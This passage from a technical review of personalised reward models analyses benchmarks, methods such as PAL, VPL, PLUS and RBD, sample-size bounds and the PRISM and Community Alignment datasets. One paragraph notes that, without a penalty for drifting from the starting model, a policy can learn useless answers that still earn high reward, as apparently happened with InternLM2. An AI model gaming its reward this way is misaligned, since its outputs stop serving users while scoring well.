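Methods that depend on identifiers can't work unmodified on this benchmark, because it has only one question from each person and none of these people appear in the training data. PAL normally learns a set of mixture weights for each identifier. The researchers replaced these with a small network that predicts the weights from the text of the user's five most recent posts. The scores are therefore for a text-based version of PAL and don't show how well identifiers work.

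The example-based methods were adapted too. VPL received the user's profile as text, and GPO received a vector computed from a written persona. All the methods were trained on choices from Chatbot Arena, with personas that Qwen3.5 9B wrote from each user's earlier questions. These personas could mention a user's interests, but they weren't inferred from the responses the user had preferred.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the three subject areas.

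| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, no persona | Llama 3.2 3B, persona | Llama 3.1 8B, no persona | Llama 3.1 8B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL, with predicted weights | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

Adding a persona helped four of the five methods with the 8B model but only two with the 3B model. PAL gained 5.5 points with one model and lost 5.9 with the other. The ordinary 3B reward model without a persona had the highest accuracy, 11 points above its 8B counterpart. That difference is larger than any effect of the persona, so the results probably depend more on how well each training run went than on the user representation.

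The comparison may also understate the persona's effect because, according to the appendix, the ordinary reward model still received some context from the user's profile even without a persona. It is unclear what PAL's weight-predicting network received when there was no profile.

The format of the user information mattered for general reward models that the researchers hadn't trained on users' histories. Adding up to ten of the user's earlier questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. The researchers then trained a language model to predict from those questions which aspects the user would want the answer to cover. With these predictions in the prompt, accuracy returned to the level without user information and often exceeded it. Both formats drew on the earlier questions, but with the predictions, the reward model no longer had to infer how those questions related to the current one.

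### Accuracy and better answers

*Personalized RewardBench* tested whether reward models' accuracy on the benchmark leads to better answers. It took six general reward models and used each one to pick the best of 16 answers by Qwen2.5 0.5B, and also to train Qwen2.5 0.5B with reinforcement learning. Another language model then checked how well the answers covered the aspects each asker wanted.

The benchmark's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the ranking by best-of-16 selection and 0.37 with the ranking after reinforcement learning. Correlations for the two parts of Ryan and colleagues' benchmark were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14. The researchers conclude that their own benchmark predicts downstream performance faithfully.

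Six models are too few for this conclusion, because a correlation across six must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The narrow margins of error that the researchers cite for each model's accuracy don't make up for the small number of models. One of the six, InternLM2 1.8B, came last on the benchmark but second in both downstream tests. Since none of the six received information about the user, the experiment provides no evidence about whether personalised reward models lead to better personalised answers.

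In the reinforcement learning experiments, the researchers also set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero. Without this penalty, a language model can learn to produce useless answers that earn high rewards. This may have happened with the 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, which scored 12% on questions about arts and 14% on questions about society before reinforcement learning, but below 1% on both afterwards.

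### Why the rankings differ

P-RLHF's high accuracy in Dong and colleagues' comparison depends on having trained vectors for the test users. In Sorensen and colleagues' experiment, every test rater was new, so P-RLHF could only have used its generic vector. Identifiers did best in the first study and examples in the second, but these results don't contradict each other, because either approach could lose under the other study's conditions.

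The amount of data per person differs just as much, even between experiments on the same dataset. In PRISM, the 1,287 participants Cai and colleagues kept had only about six dialogues each. In TL;DR, they removed workers with fewer than 50 choices, and the 40 who remained had about 3,750 pairs each, enough to train a vector or even a separate model for each worker. To imitate users who give less feedback, they limited training to 100 or 150 pairs per seen worker and adaptation to 50 pairs per unseen one. A result for "TL;DR" can therefore describe users with thousands of choices or with fifty, and P-RLHF's results on P-SOUPS show that such a difference can reverse a ranking.

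The conflicting results on examples in the prompt have more to do with training. Dong and colleagues gave three examples to a language model that they had not trained to use them. Its accuracy on TL;DR was 49%, whereas a model with no information about the user could reach 64%. It therefore could not identify even the summaries that most workers prefer, so its low accuracy is weak evidence against using examples to represent users.

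Sorensen and colleagues instead fine-tuned their model on examples from many raters and gave it up to 32 at a time. The number of examples mattered too, since on OpinionQA two examples provided about a third of the usable information that 32 did, and four about half. Their task was also easier to learn from examples, because a survey answer reveals an opinion directly, while a choice between two long responses can have many explanations.

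This may also explain why written personas beat examples in some studies and not in others. A persona contains no more evidence about the user than the choices it came from, but it can remove the need for the reward model to interpret those choices. This should help most when the reward model is small, as in the tests of PLUS, or has had little training on examples. Ryan and colleagues' 70B judge did better with examples than with personas.

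## How many people and how many comparisons the training data needs

A developer collecting 10,000 comparisons could ask 100 people for 100 each, or 10,000 people for one each. A reward model needs data from many people to learn how they differ, and several choices from each person to learn what that person likes. The best split therefore depends on where the user representation gets its information.

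### More raters or more comparisons each

Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far the training loss can be from the true loss across the whole population. If m raters make n comparisons each, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

|true loss − training loss| ≤ (g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))) / (3m), where g = ln(2/δ)

The loss here is the Bradley-Terry loss, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. W, the within-rater variance, measures how much the loss varies between one rater's comparisons. B, the between-rater variance, measures how much the average loss differs from rater to rater. B is high when a model predicts the majority's choices well and the minority's badly.

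The training loss is an average of m raters' averages. Each rater's average has a variance of W/n + B, so the variance of the training loss is

(W/n + B)/m = W/(mn) + B/m

Collecting more comparisons from the same raters reduces W/(mn) but not B/m. If the total number of comparisons mn is fixed, W/(mn) is fixed too, and B/m shrinks as the number of raters m grows. The bound is therefore lowest with one comparison per rater.

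The table shows the bound for δ = 0.05, W = 0.04 and B = 0.01. These variances are invented for illustration.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.273 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |

With 100 raters, going from 100 comparisons each to an unlimited number lowers the bound by only 0.001. Spreading the original 10,000 comparisons over 10,000 raters, one each, makes the bound about seven times smaller.

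The bound is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting a model's error. If the loss is capped at 10 before rescaling, an error of 0.043 corresponds to 0.43 on the original scale, where guessing at random has a loss of 0.69. The bound is too loose to give much idea of how good a model trained on 100 raters would be.

Barreto and colleagues acknowledge that collecting only a few comparisons from each of many raters isn't always feasible. Recruiting a rater also costs money, and if it costs as much as r comparisons, a fixed budget gives the lowest variance with n = √(rW/B) comparisons per rater. For r = 25 and the variances above, n is ten. Collecting one or a hundred per rater instead would make the typical error about 60% larger.

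The bound holds for a single model fixed before anyone looks at the data, so it applies more directly to a test set than to a training set. If accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 25 test users has a standard error of at least 2 points, even with thousands of comparisons from each user.

Training instead picks the best-fitting model from many possible ones, and some will fit well by luck. Barreto and colleagues account for this in a second bound, which grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models. With a million such models and the same variances, the guarantee for 10,000 raters weakens from 0.006 to 0.014.

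A personalised reward model can represent more patterns of preference than a pooled one, so it may need more data. But if tastes differ, the personalised model may reduce B by making predictions about equally accurate for everyone.

### Why one comparison per person is usually too few

A low bound means that the training loss is a reliable estimate of the true loss, but the true loss may still be high. With one comparison per person, most personalised models could not improve on a pooled one, because an identifier that occurs only once doesn't connect a choice to any other choice. A learned embedding could memorise that choice, but the data would contain no other choices by the same person to test whether the embedding had captured their taste.

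Methods that infer taste from preference examples need at least two comparisons from each training user, one as an example and another to predict. Barreto and colleagues show how to apply their second bound here by treating the fitting of a user's weights as part of the model's prediction. The model first receives some of the user's choices and then predicts another.

If a method uses ten examples per user, each rater has to make at least 11 comparisons, ten as examples and one to predict. A budget of 10,000 comparisons is then enough for 909 raters. If each contributes one prediction and the variances are unchanged, the single-model bound is 0.022. With 30 examples per user, the budget covers only 322 raters and the bound is 0.038, almost as high as for 100 raters with 100 comparisons each. In practice, a method can use each comparison in turn as the one to predict, so it can learn more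 from the same data than this calculation suggests.

Barreto and colleagues assume abundant training data and only a few choices from each new user. In their simulations, predictions for new users improved as the number of training raters increased, but the simulations can't show how many real people a developer would need.

### Which raters to include

A thousand raters with the same taste would teach a model little about how people differ. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies how varied the raters must be when each user's score is a weighted sum of shared reward features.

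In Kang's setting, a fixed group of users sends prompts to a language model. In each round, the model samples a few responses, a user picks one, and the developer refits the features and user weights to all the choices so far. The regret in a round is the true reward of the user's best response minus the true reward of the response the model ranks first. Kang counts learning as efficient if the total regret stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. For comparisons collected in advance, the equivalent standard is that reducing the expected regret tenfold requires only a fixed number of extra comparisons each time.

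The theory assumes that users' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two responses, and that their true rewards are among those the reward model can represent. The features and weights must lie within fixed limits, and the features must vary continuously. For almost every prompt, each user must also have a single best response that beats all others by at least a fixed margin. This last assumption is demanding, because a language model can often write two answers that a user would like equally. Kang argues that people's choices between such close alternatives are often unreliable anyway.

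User diversity concerns errors in the learned features. Suppose the model has the correct user weights, but its features differ from the true ones by a vector g. The score for user u is then wrong by w_u · g. Averaged over users, the squared error is

gᵀGg, where G is the average of w_u w_uᵀ

Users are diverse in Kang's sense if this quantity cannot get arbitrarily close to zero for errors that lead to worse recommendations. It is enough for the users' weights to span all K dimensions, because any error in the features then changes at least one user's scores. Spanning K dimensions takes at least K users.

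Suppose the two features are conciseness and warmth, and two users have weights (1, 0) and (2, 0). Neither cares about warmth, so their choices contain no information about whether the model measures it correctly. If the error is g = (0, 1), then gᵀGg = 0. Adding a third user with weights (1, 1) raises this value to 1/3, because this user's choices depend on warmth.

Users' weights can span every dimension and still provide little information. Two users with weights of (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.9) on conciseness and warmth span both dimensions but have almost the same taste. Detecting an error that makes conciseness look better and warmth look worse by the same amount would take roughly 200 times as many comparisons from them as from users with weights of (2, 0) and (0, 2).

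Kang calls diversity both sufficient and necessary for keeping total regret bounded. It is sufficient because, under the assumptions, a simple procedure that always refits to past choices achieves this. It is supposedly necessary because, without diversity, the worst-case total regret of every learning method in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

However, the claim that diversity is necessary seems to be empty, because Kang's assumptions already guarantee diversity. A lemma in the appendix proves from these assumptions that any model whose recommendations are worse by a given amount must also fit users' choices worse by some minimum amount, and another theorem in the paper proves that this property is equivalent to diversity. As the example shows, if nobody cares about warmth, an error in the warmth feature changes nobody's score, so it can't lead to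 a worse recommendation for any of these users.

Diversity matters much more for unseen users, whom Kang's regret doesn't cover. If all training users care only about conciseness, training doesn't reward learning a warmth feature. A new user with weights (0, 1) then won't get good predictions however many choices they make, because the developer fits only the user's weights and leaves the features unchanged. Recruiting people whose tastes differ in as many ways as possible therefore helps with unseen users.

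Kang tested the theory in three simulated runs with ten users and ten features. In all three, total regret levelled off within 400,000 rounds. The last recommendation that was not the best available came in rounds 102,781, 225,496 and 379,720 respectively. Even the fastest run needed more than 10,000 choices per user before the errors stopped, so bounded regret can still require far more feedback than a real person would give.

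### What each representation needs

A dataset can support personalisation by recording rater IDs, including several choices from each person, having different people judge the same responses, and including the raters' own descriptions of themselves. The table shows which of these four features each representation needs in its training data, and what it needs from a new user.

| Representation | Rater IDs | Several choices per person | Shared responses | Survey text | From a new user |
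|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model or learned embedding | Yes | Yes, preferably many | No | No | Enough choices to fit new parameters |
| CoPL's network embeddings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Choices between responses that seen users also judged |
| Reward features and user weights | Yes | Yes | Only for PReF's starting values | No | About 10 to 30 choices in simulations |
| Preference examples, as a vector or text | Yes | Yes, at least one more than the number of examples | No | No | A few choices |
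| Inferred persona | Yes | Yes | No | No | A few choices |
| Stated persona | No | No | No | Yes | Survey answers or a self-description |

One comparison per person is enough with stated personas, though it is too few for other methods. The survey describes the user, so even a single choice helps the model learn how people with similar profiles choose. A developer can therefore recruit as many different people as possible. But several raters should share each important characteristic, so that the model doesn't treat a rare profile as an identifier.

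Rater IDs are worth keeping even for stated personas, because without them a developer can't make sure that the people in the test set are absent from the training data. The published dataset has to include the rater ID for each choice, since nobody can reconstruct which choices came from the same person once the IDs are gone.

Having several people judge the same pairs of responses is useful even when the method doesn't require it. If two people choose differently between the same two responses, the difference can't be due to the prompt or the text. If each person judges only their own conversations, differences in taste are harder to separate from differences in what people ask about. However, sharing pairs reduces the variety of the data. If ten people judge every pair, 10,000 comparisons cover only 1,000 pairs.

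### PRISM and Community Alignment

The two main datasets of real choices meet these requirements to different degrees. The figures below come from the versions that Verhoeven and colleagues used. Their version of Community Alignment is a balanced English subset. The numbers per person are averages calculated from their totals.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment, English subset |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 1,400 | About 770 |
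| Conversations per person | 6 | 23 |
| Turns per person | 19 | 59 |
| Preference pairs per person | 41 | 178 |
| Responses per turn | 3.75 on average at first, then 2 | 4 |
| Metadata fields about each person | 77 | 28 |
| Different people judge the same responses | No | Yes, for some prompts |

PRISM and Community Alignment both have rater IDs and several choices per person, so developers can use either to train embeddings, reward features and models that take preference examples. PRISM has more information for stated personas. CoPL's network and PReF's starting values need responses that several people have rated, and of the two datasets only Community Alignment provides them.

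The Community Alignment subset has more than twice as many preference pairs as PRISM but only about half as many people. With the variances from the earlier example, Barreto and colleagues' bound for a single model is 0.009 for PRISM and 0.012 for the subset. PRISM would therefore give a more reliable estimate of the average loss across the population, while the subset contains more evidence about each person.

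The number of pairs overstates how much evidence each dataset has about a person. In Community Alignment, each choice of the best of four responses produces three pairs, so the 178 pairs per person come from about 59 choices. A PRISM participant's 41 pairs come from about six conversations, so they may cover few topics.

Some pairs also contain little information about individual taste. The first responses in a PRISM conversation come from different language models, and most people like some of these models better than others. A choice between a good model and a poor one mostly shows which model is better. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the strongest predictor of how well a reward model judged a PRISM pair was which models wrote the two responses. Later turns avoid this problem because both responses come from the same model, as they do throughout Community Alignment.

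The bound also assumes that raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve, so how developers recruit them matters. In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave that aimed to include more people with less education. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or in the topics discussed, so they consider recruitment the most significant difference. A developer who adds an under-represented group late may therefore need to check whether the new raters differ from the earlier ones in taste or in how they were recruited.

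## Whether the gains hold on real people's preferences

Personalised reward models can beat pooled ones by more than 20 percentage points on simulated users. On real people's choices between chatbot responses, the gain is rarely above 5 points, and in several experiments there was none.

### Why simulated users are easier

Most simulated users belong to a few types and always follow their type's rule. They also often judge pairs that researchers selected because the types disagree. To see how this affects the possible gain, suppose that two equally large groups have opposite preferences on a share d of pairs and the same preferences on the rest. Everyone picks the response they prefer with probability c. A perfect personalised model is then right with probability c on every pair. A perfect pooled model does equally well where the groups agree, but is right only half the time where they disagree.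 The gain from personalisation is therefore

d × (c − 0.5)

On UltraFeedback-P-2, where the two users disagree on every pair and never contradict themselves, personalisation can raise accuracy by up to 50 points. If two groups of users disagreed on 20% of pairs and people picked the response they prefer 75% of the time, the maximum gain would be 5 points. A model that achieved a fifth of that would gain one point, which is less than the margin of error of many tests.

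The gain is also easier to achieve when there are only a few types of user. A model trained on thousands of choices from each of two types can learn both thoroughly, and then only has to classify a new user as one or the other. A real new user may combine tastes in a way that nobody in the training data did.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD) to separate what a population likes from what individuals like. Like LoRe, it learns shared features from a frozen reward model's representations, but it splits each user's weights into two parts:

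w_u = w_pop + δ_u

Here w_pop is the same for everyone and δ_u is user u's personal deviation. If w_pop is (1.5, 1.5), the two users with weights of (2, 1) and (1, 2) on conciseness and warmth have deviations of (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Response A, rated (0.9, 0.2), and response B, rated (0.3, 0.8), both score 1.65 with the shared weights, so only the deviations determine which response each user prefers.

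Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus separate penalties on the size of the shared and personal parts. Afterwards, the researchers set every δ_u to zero and measure accuracy again. If the model has learned individual tastes, its accuracy should fall.

The test used 200 users from the English part of Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 preference pairs each. The base reward model was right on 64.0% of held-out pairs, and RBD raised this by 3.0 points. Setting the deviations to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 points, less than the 0.19-point variation between runs. The whole gain therefore came from learning what these users liked as a group.

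Eldagla and colleagues got the same result at all nine penalty strengths they tried, including zero, so it was not caused by too strong a penalty hiding individual tastes. They also got the same result for the 141 users with at least 200 pairs and for the 37 with at least 250.

To test adaptation to new users, the researchers learned the features and shared weights from 140 users, froze them, and fitted only a deviation for each of the other 60. The base reward model's accuracy for these 60 users was 63.8%.

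| Pairs from each new user | Shared weights only | With a personal deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The shared weights worked about as well for new users as for those in the training data, and adding a personal deviation never helped. With five or ten pairs, the deviation lowered performance by about a point, probably because it fitted accidental features of those few choices.

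The result on PRISM was similar. Shared weights raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3% on one split of the data, but scoring responses with another randomly chosen user's weights worked practically as well as using the user's own.

### Could the method have detected individual tastes?

A null result means little if the method can't detect individual tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data with such tastes built in. The first test used the 60 simulated users from their comparison of RBD and LoRe, who all judged responses from the same pool. The base reward model was right 48% of the time, and a single scoring direction for all users was right 52% of the time. Using each user's own direction raised this to 91%, but using another user's direction gave only 58%.

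The second test used the real response pairs from PRISM. The researchers took the difference between the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses and replaced its component along one direction with an artificial preference, which pointed one way for half of the users and the opposite way for the other half. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy was 54% without the artificial preference and 83% with it, so a short history is enough to recover a preference of this kind.

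However, the planted preference was very strong. A vector of 4,096 numbers typically has a component of only 1/64 of its length along a random direction. The weakest planted component was half the median length of the real differences, so it was roughly 32 times as large as a typical natural one. The test doesn't show whether RBD would detect a slight preference for warmth from the same amount of data.

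RBD could also miss preferences that depend on the topic, because it gives each user one set of weights for all prompts. Someone who wants short recipes but long medical answers may appear to have no preference about length. RBD also relies on the frozen representations of a single reward model, which may not retain every difference that people care about. Eldagla and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover from these representations and data, and do not claim that people lack individual preferences.

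### The error in LoRe's data

According to Eldagla and colleagues, an error in LoRe's released code inflated its published results, which had suggested that shared features and a few user weights predict real people's choices well. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected text reached the reward model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the rejected response from this punctuation without learning anything about preferences. The test data contained the same extra punctuation.

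When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the base reward model's. They say the LoRe researchers confirmed in private correspondence that the error affected the published figures. The code is public, so other researchers can check the explanation themselves.

On Community Alignment with corrected data, LoRe was 3.2 points less accurate than the base reward model. LoRe had memorised its training data, predicting 99.5% of the training pairs correctly but only 61% of the test pairs, whereas RBD predicted 72.5% and 67%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LoRe, because the researchers switched off its penalty for departing from the base model. They consider this the most favourable setting for LoRe, but the base model was more accurate, so keeping the penalty might have helped.

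The error doesn't seem to have affected later studies that tested LoRe. Any model trained on the faulty data, including a pooled one, should score close to 98%. But Cai and colleagues report 63.0% for LoRe on PRISM and 64.4% for a pooled model, while Lee and colleagues report 59.7% and 60.2% for unseen users. Cai and colleagues also report 59.5% for an untrained base model, which is close to the 59.0% in the corrected data.

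### PLUS on PRISM

PLUS, which trains a summariser to describe users in words, beat the pooled model by about 11 points on the simulated users of UltraFeedback-P-2. Nam and colleagues also trained it on 1,000 PRISM participants and tested it on new conversations by the same people and on conversations by 308 others.

| Model | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 59.8% | 62.9% |
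| Distributional preference learning | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| Vector from VPL's encoder | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Examples in the prompt | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| Summary from PLUS | 62.9% | 59.7% |
| User's own importance ratings | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PLUS was the most accurate method for users seen in training, 3.1 points above the pooled model. But distributional preference learning, which predicts an average score and its variance without any information about the user, came within 1.1 points of PLUS. The test set had about 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points.

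For unseen users, every model with information about the user was less accurate than the pooled model. A model that learns to ignore useless information should match the pooled model, so the drop of 3.2 points for PLUS suggests that it learned links between summaries and choices that didn't hold for other people. A difference this small could also be chance. Nam and colleagues attribute the poor results to a dataset that is small for the variety of preferences in it.

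PLUS's summaries produced a more impressive result when GPT-4o used them to write responses for unseen participants. These responses beat GPT-4o's ordinary ones 72% of the time. However, the judge was a reward model that received the participants' importance ratings. A similar model, in the last row of the table, was no better than the pooled model at predicting unseen people's choices. Some of the personalised responses also mentioned the user's preferences outright, such as an answer about welfare cuts that referred to the importance the user placed on safety. A judge with the same ratings in its prompt may reward such references even if the user would find them odd.

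### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven and colleagues studied what pooled reward models learn from the same two datasets. They gave each preference pair a memorisation score, which is the average probability a model assigns to the recorded choice after training with the pair, minus the average after training without it. For example, averages of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.5. They estimated these scores by training a one-billion-parameter model on each of 25 subsets of the data, with each pair in 20 of them.

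On PRISM, models memorised pairs in which the participant had rated one response far above the other. A larger gap between the ratings made predictions much better for pairs in the training data, but hardly better for new ones. One might have expected models to memorise close calls instead, because general rules can't settle them.

The models had also learned general rules, such as favouring longer responses and those that comply with the request, and had memorised many exceptions to them. On PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorisation scores included brief chosen responses, some only one word long. A personalised model might account for such a choice by the user's taste for brevity, but a pooled model can only treat it as an exception.

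Memorisation scores varied much more among one person's pairs than between people. This suggests that most exceptions depend on the particular prompt and responses. If they came mainly from people with unusual tastes, some users should have had consistently high scores. However, the scores of individual pairs are noisy because each pair was held out of only five training runs.

Information about the user might help with one group of pairs, those in which the responses took sides on controversial political subjects. People's preferences between such responses depend on their own opinions, and predictions for these pairs were only moderately accurate, even after training.

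These findings are also a reason to be careful with small gains on real data. Participants in Community Alignment's second recruitment wave were less educated than those in the first. A model given a user ID or an education level could learn how the two waves differed and appear to have learned individual taste. Even shared preferences may not carry over to other data. In Eldagla and colleagues' tests, a scoring direction learned from PRISM was right on 59.8% of Community Alignment pairs, below the base reward model's 63.6%.

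### Profiles from social media posts

The personas in the training data may be too artificial to teach a model how real people differ. Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, used a language model to write 826 profiles from people's posts on Bluesky. In an audit of 50 profiles, the posts supported 88% of the claims.

The researchers asked a language model which of two responses each of these people would prefer, and trained five smaller models on its answers. They tested the smaller models on PRISM's conversations about values and controversial subjects, and compared the results with those from training on invented profiles. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

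| Model | No training | Invented profiles | Profiles from posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.707 | 0.718 | 0.721 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.667 | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.676 |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.548 | 0.695 | 0.681 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.489 | 0.664 | 0.663 |

Profiles from real posts did better than invented ones for only one of the five models. The researchers think this is because they had to reduce each profile to PRISM's categories, such as age and birthplace. The language model gave 87% of the training pairs the same label with either kind of profile, so the two training sets were largely the same.

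The labels may have stayed the same because of the format, or because one response was usually better for nearly everyone. Because a language model supplied all the labels, training could teach the smaller models only to reproduce its predictions about people. The same 826 profiles did better than invented ones in most tests of recommending books, films and news, where the researchers could use the full text.

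### Positive results with real people

Other studies have found gains on real people's choices. The pooled column in the table below shows the accuracy of a model trained without information about the user. The studies selected different pairs, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Data | Pooled | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling | PRISM, unseen users | 64.2% | 64.9% |
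| Meta Reward Modeling | TL;DR, unseen users | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| Variational reward factorisation | PRISM, unseen users | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Variational reward factorisation | TL;DR, unseen users | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Value profiles | PRISM, unseen users | 56.6% | 60.4% |
| P-RLHF | TL;DR, seen users | 64% | 68% |
| P-GenRM | PRISM | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM | Chatbot Arena | 67.2% | 72.7% |

Few published methods show such gains. Cai and colleagues tested six earlier personalised methods on PRISM, and none beat the pooled model overall. Ryan and colleagues trained GPO, VPL and PAL on the PRISM part of their benchmark, using Llama 3.1 8B. The three methods scored between 54% and 58%, while pooled reward models reached more than 63%.

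The gains may also have causes other than personalisation, such as P-GenRM's written reasoning and variational reward factorisation's more cautious predictions. Either could help a model that has no information about the user.

It is similarly unclear how much of Meta Reward Modeling's gain on PRISM comes from personalisation. Cai and colleagues adapted the weights to each user in a single training step with a learning rate of 0.001. With the optimiser they used, this changes each weight by about 0.001, so better shared features could account for much of the gain. However, they report that the advantage grew when new users supplied more examples, as it should if the personal weights matter. A version of their model on a newer base reached 65.3% overall, but that base was already 0.8 points more accurate before training.

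The method's advantage for hard-to-model users is also difficult to interpret. On PRISM, its accuracy averaged 38% for the worst tenth of users, and earlier methods did worse. But some users will score low by chance. PRISM participants average 19 conversation turns each, and Cai and colleagues used half of these, about ten per person, for testing. If the true accuracy were 65% for everyone and each person had ten independent test choices, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. The users with the lowest scores may therefore not have unusual tastes.

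Tests in which people judge the responses themselves are more convincing, but few isolate personalisation. Volunteers preferred the personalised responses of PReF and FSPO in about two thirds of comparisons, but in both cases something other than individual taste could explain the preference. *PRISM-X* isolated personalisation better by comparing P-RLHF with ordinary DPO trained on the same choices, and found only a small advantage for P-RLHF.

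### Four explanations for the small gains

Researchers most often offer scarce data as the explanation. This fits the slightly larger gains on TL;DR, where each worker made many more choices than a PRISM participant. But more data didn't help in Eldagla and colleagues' experiment, even for users with over 250 pairs, and 15 pairs were enough to recover a strong planted preference. If real users had equally strong and simple preferences, RBD should have found them, though there may still be too little data to detect weaker ones.

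People may also choose inconsistently, which would limit how accurately any model can predict their choices. Current reward models are probably well below that limit. Without any information about the user, GPT-4.1 predicted 74% of the choices made by the 308 unseen participants in Nam and colleagues' study, so at least that share was predictable. The study's pooled reward model, which had only half a billion parameters, reached 63% for the same people. A method that gains 2 points over such a model may have learned more about what everyone likes rather than how individual users differ.

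A third possibility is that the situation matters more than the person. Someone may want different things from a recipe and a political argument, so their earlier choices would be a poor guide to the next one. Nam and colleagues assume the opposite in their test on PRISM, which uses a participant's preferences in some conversations to predict their choices in another. Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that memorisation varies mostly within users supports the situational explanation, as do the larger gains on TL;DR, where every task is to summarise a Reddit post. P-GenRM has the largest gain in the table, which may be because it writes a new persona for each prompt, but its written reasoning could also be responsible.

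People's tastes may also differ little on most of the pairs in these datasets. One response is often clearly better, and even people with unusual tastes will then agree. This explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment, whose creators prompted a model to write responses that reflect different values.

Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, but existing datasets can't separate the other three. Researchers could begin by asking people to judge the same pair twice, some weeks apart. Let p(h) be the probability that person h picks the first response. If the two judgements are independent, the rate at which people agree with themselves exceeds the rate at which two random people agree by

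2 × the variance of p(h) across people

Suppose that 60% of people pick the short answer 80% of the time and the other 40% pick it 20% of the time. A person asked twice will then make the same choice 68% of the time, but two random people will agree only 51% of the time. If everyone picks the short answer 60% of the time, both figures are 52% and there is no individual taste to learn. Community Alignment already shows how often different people agree on the same pair, so the only missing data are repeated judgements by the same person. If those data showed large differences between people, the next step would be to test whether the differences persist across topics.
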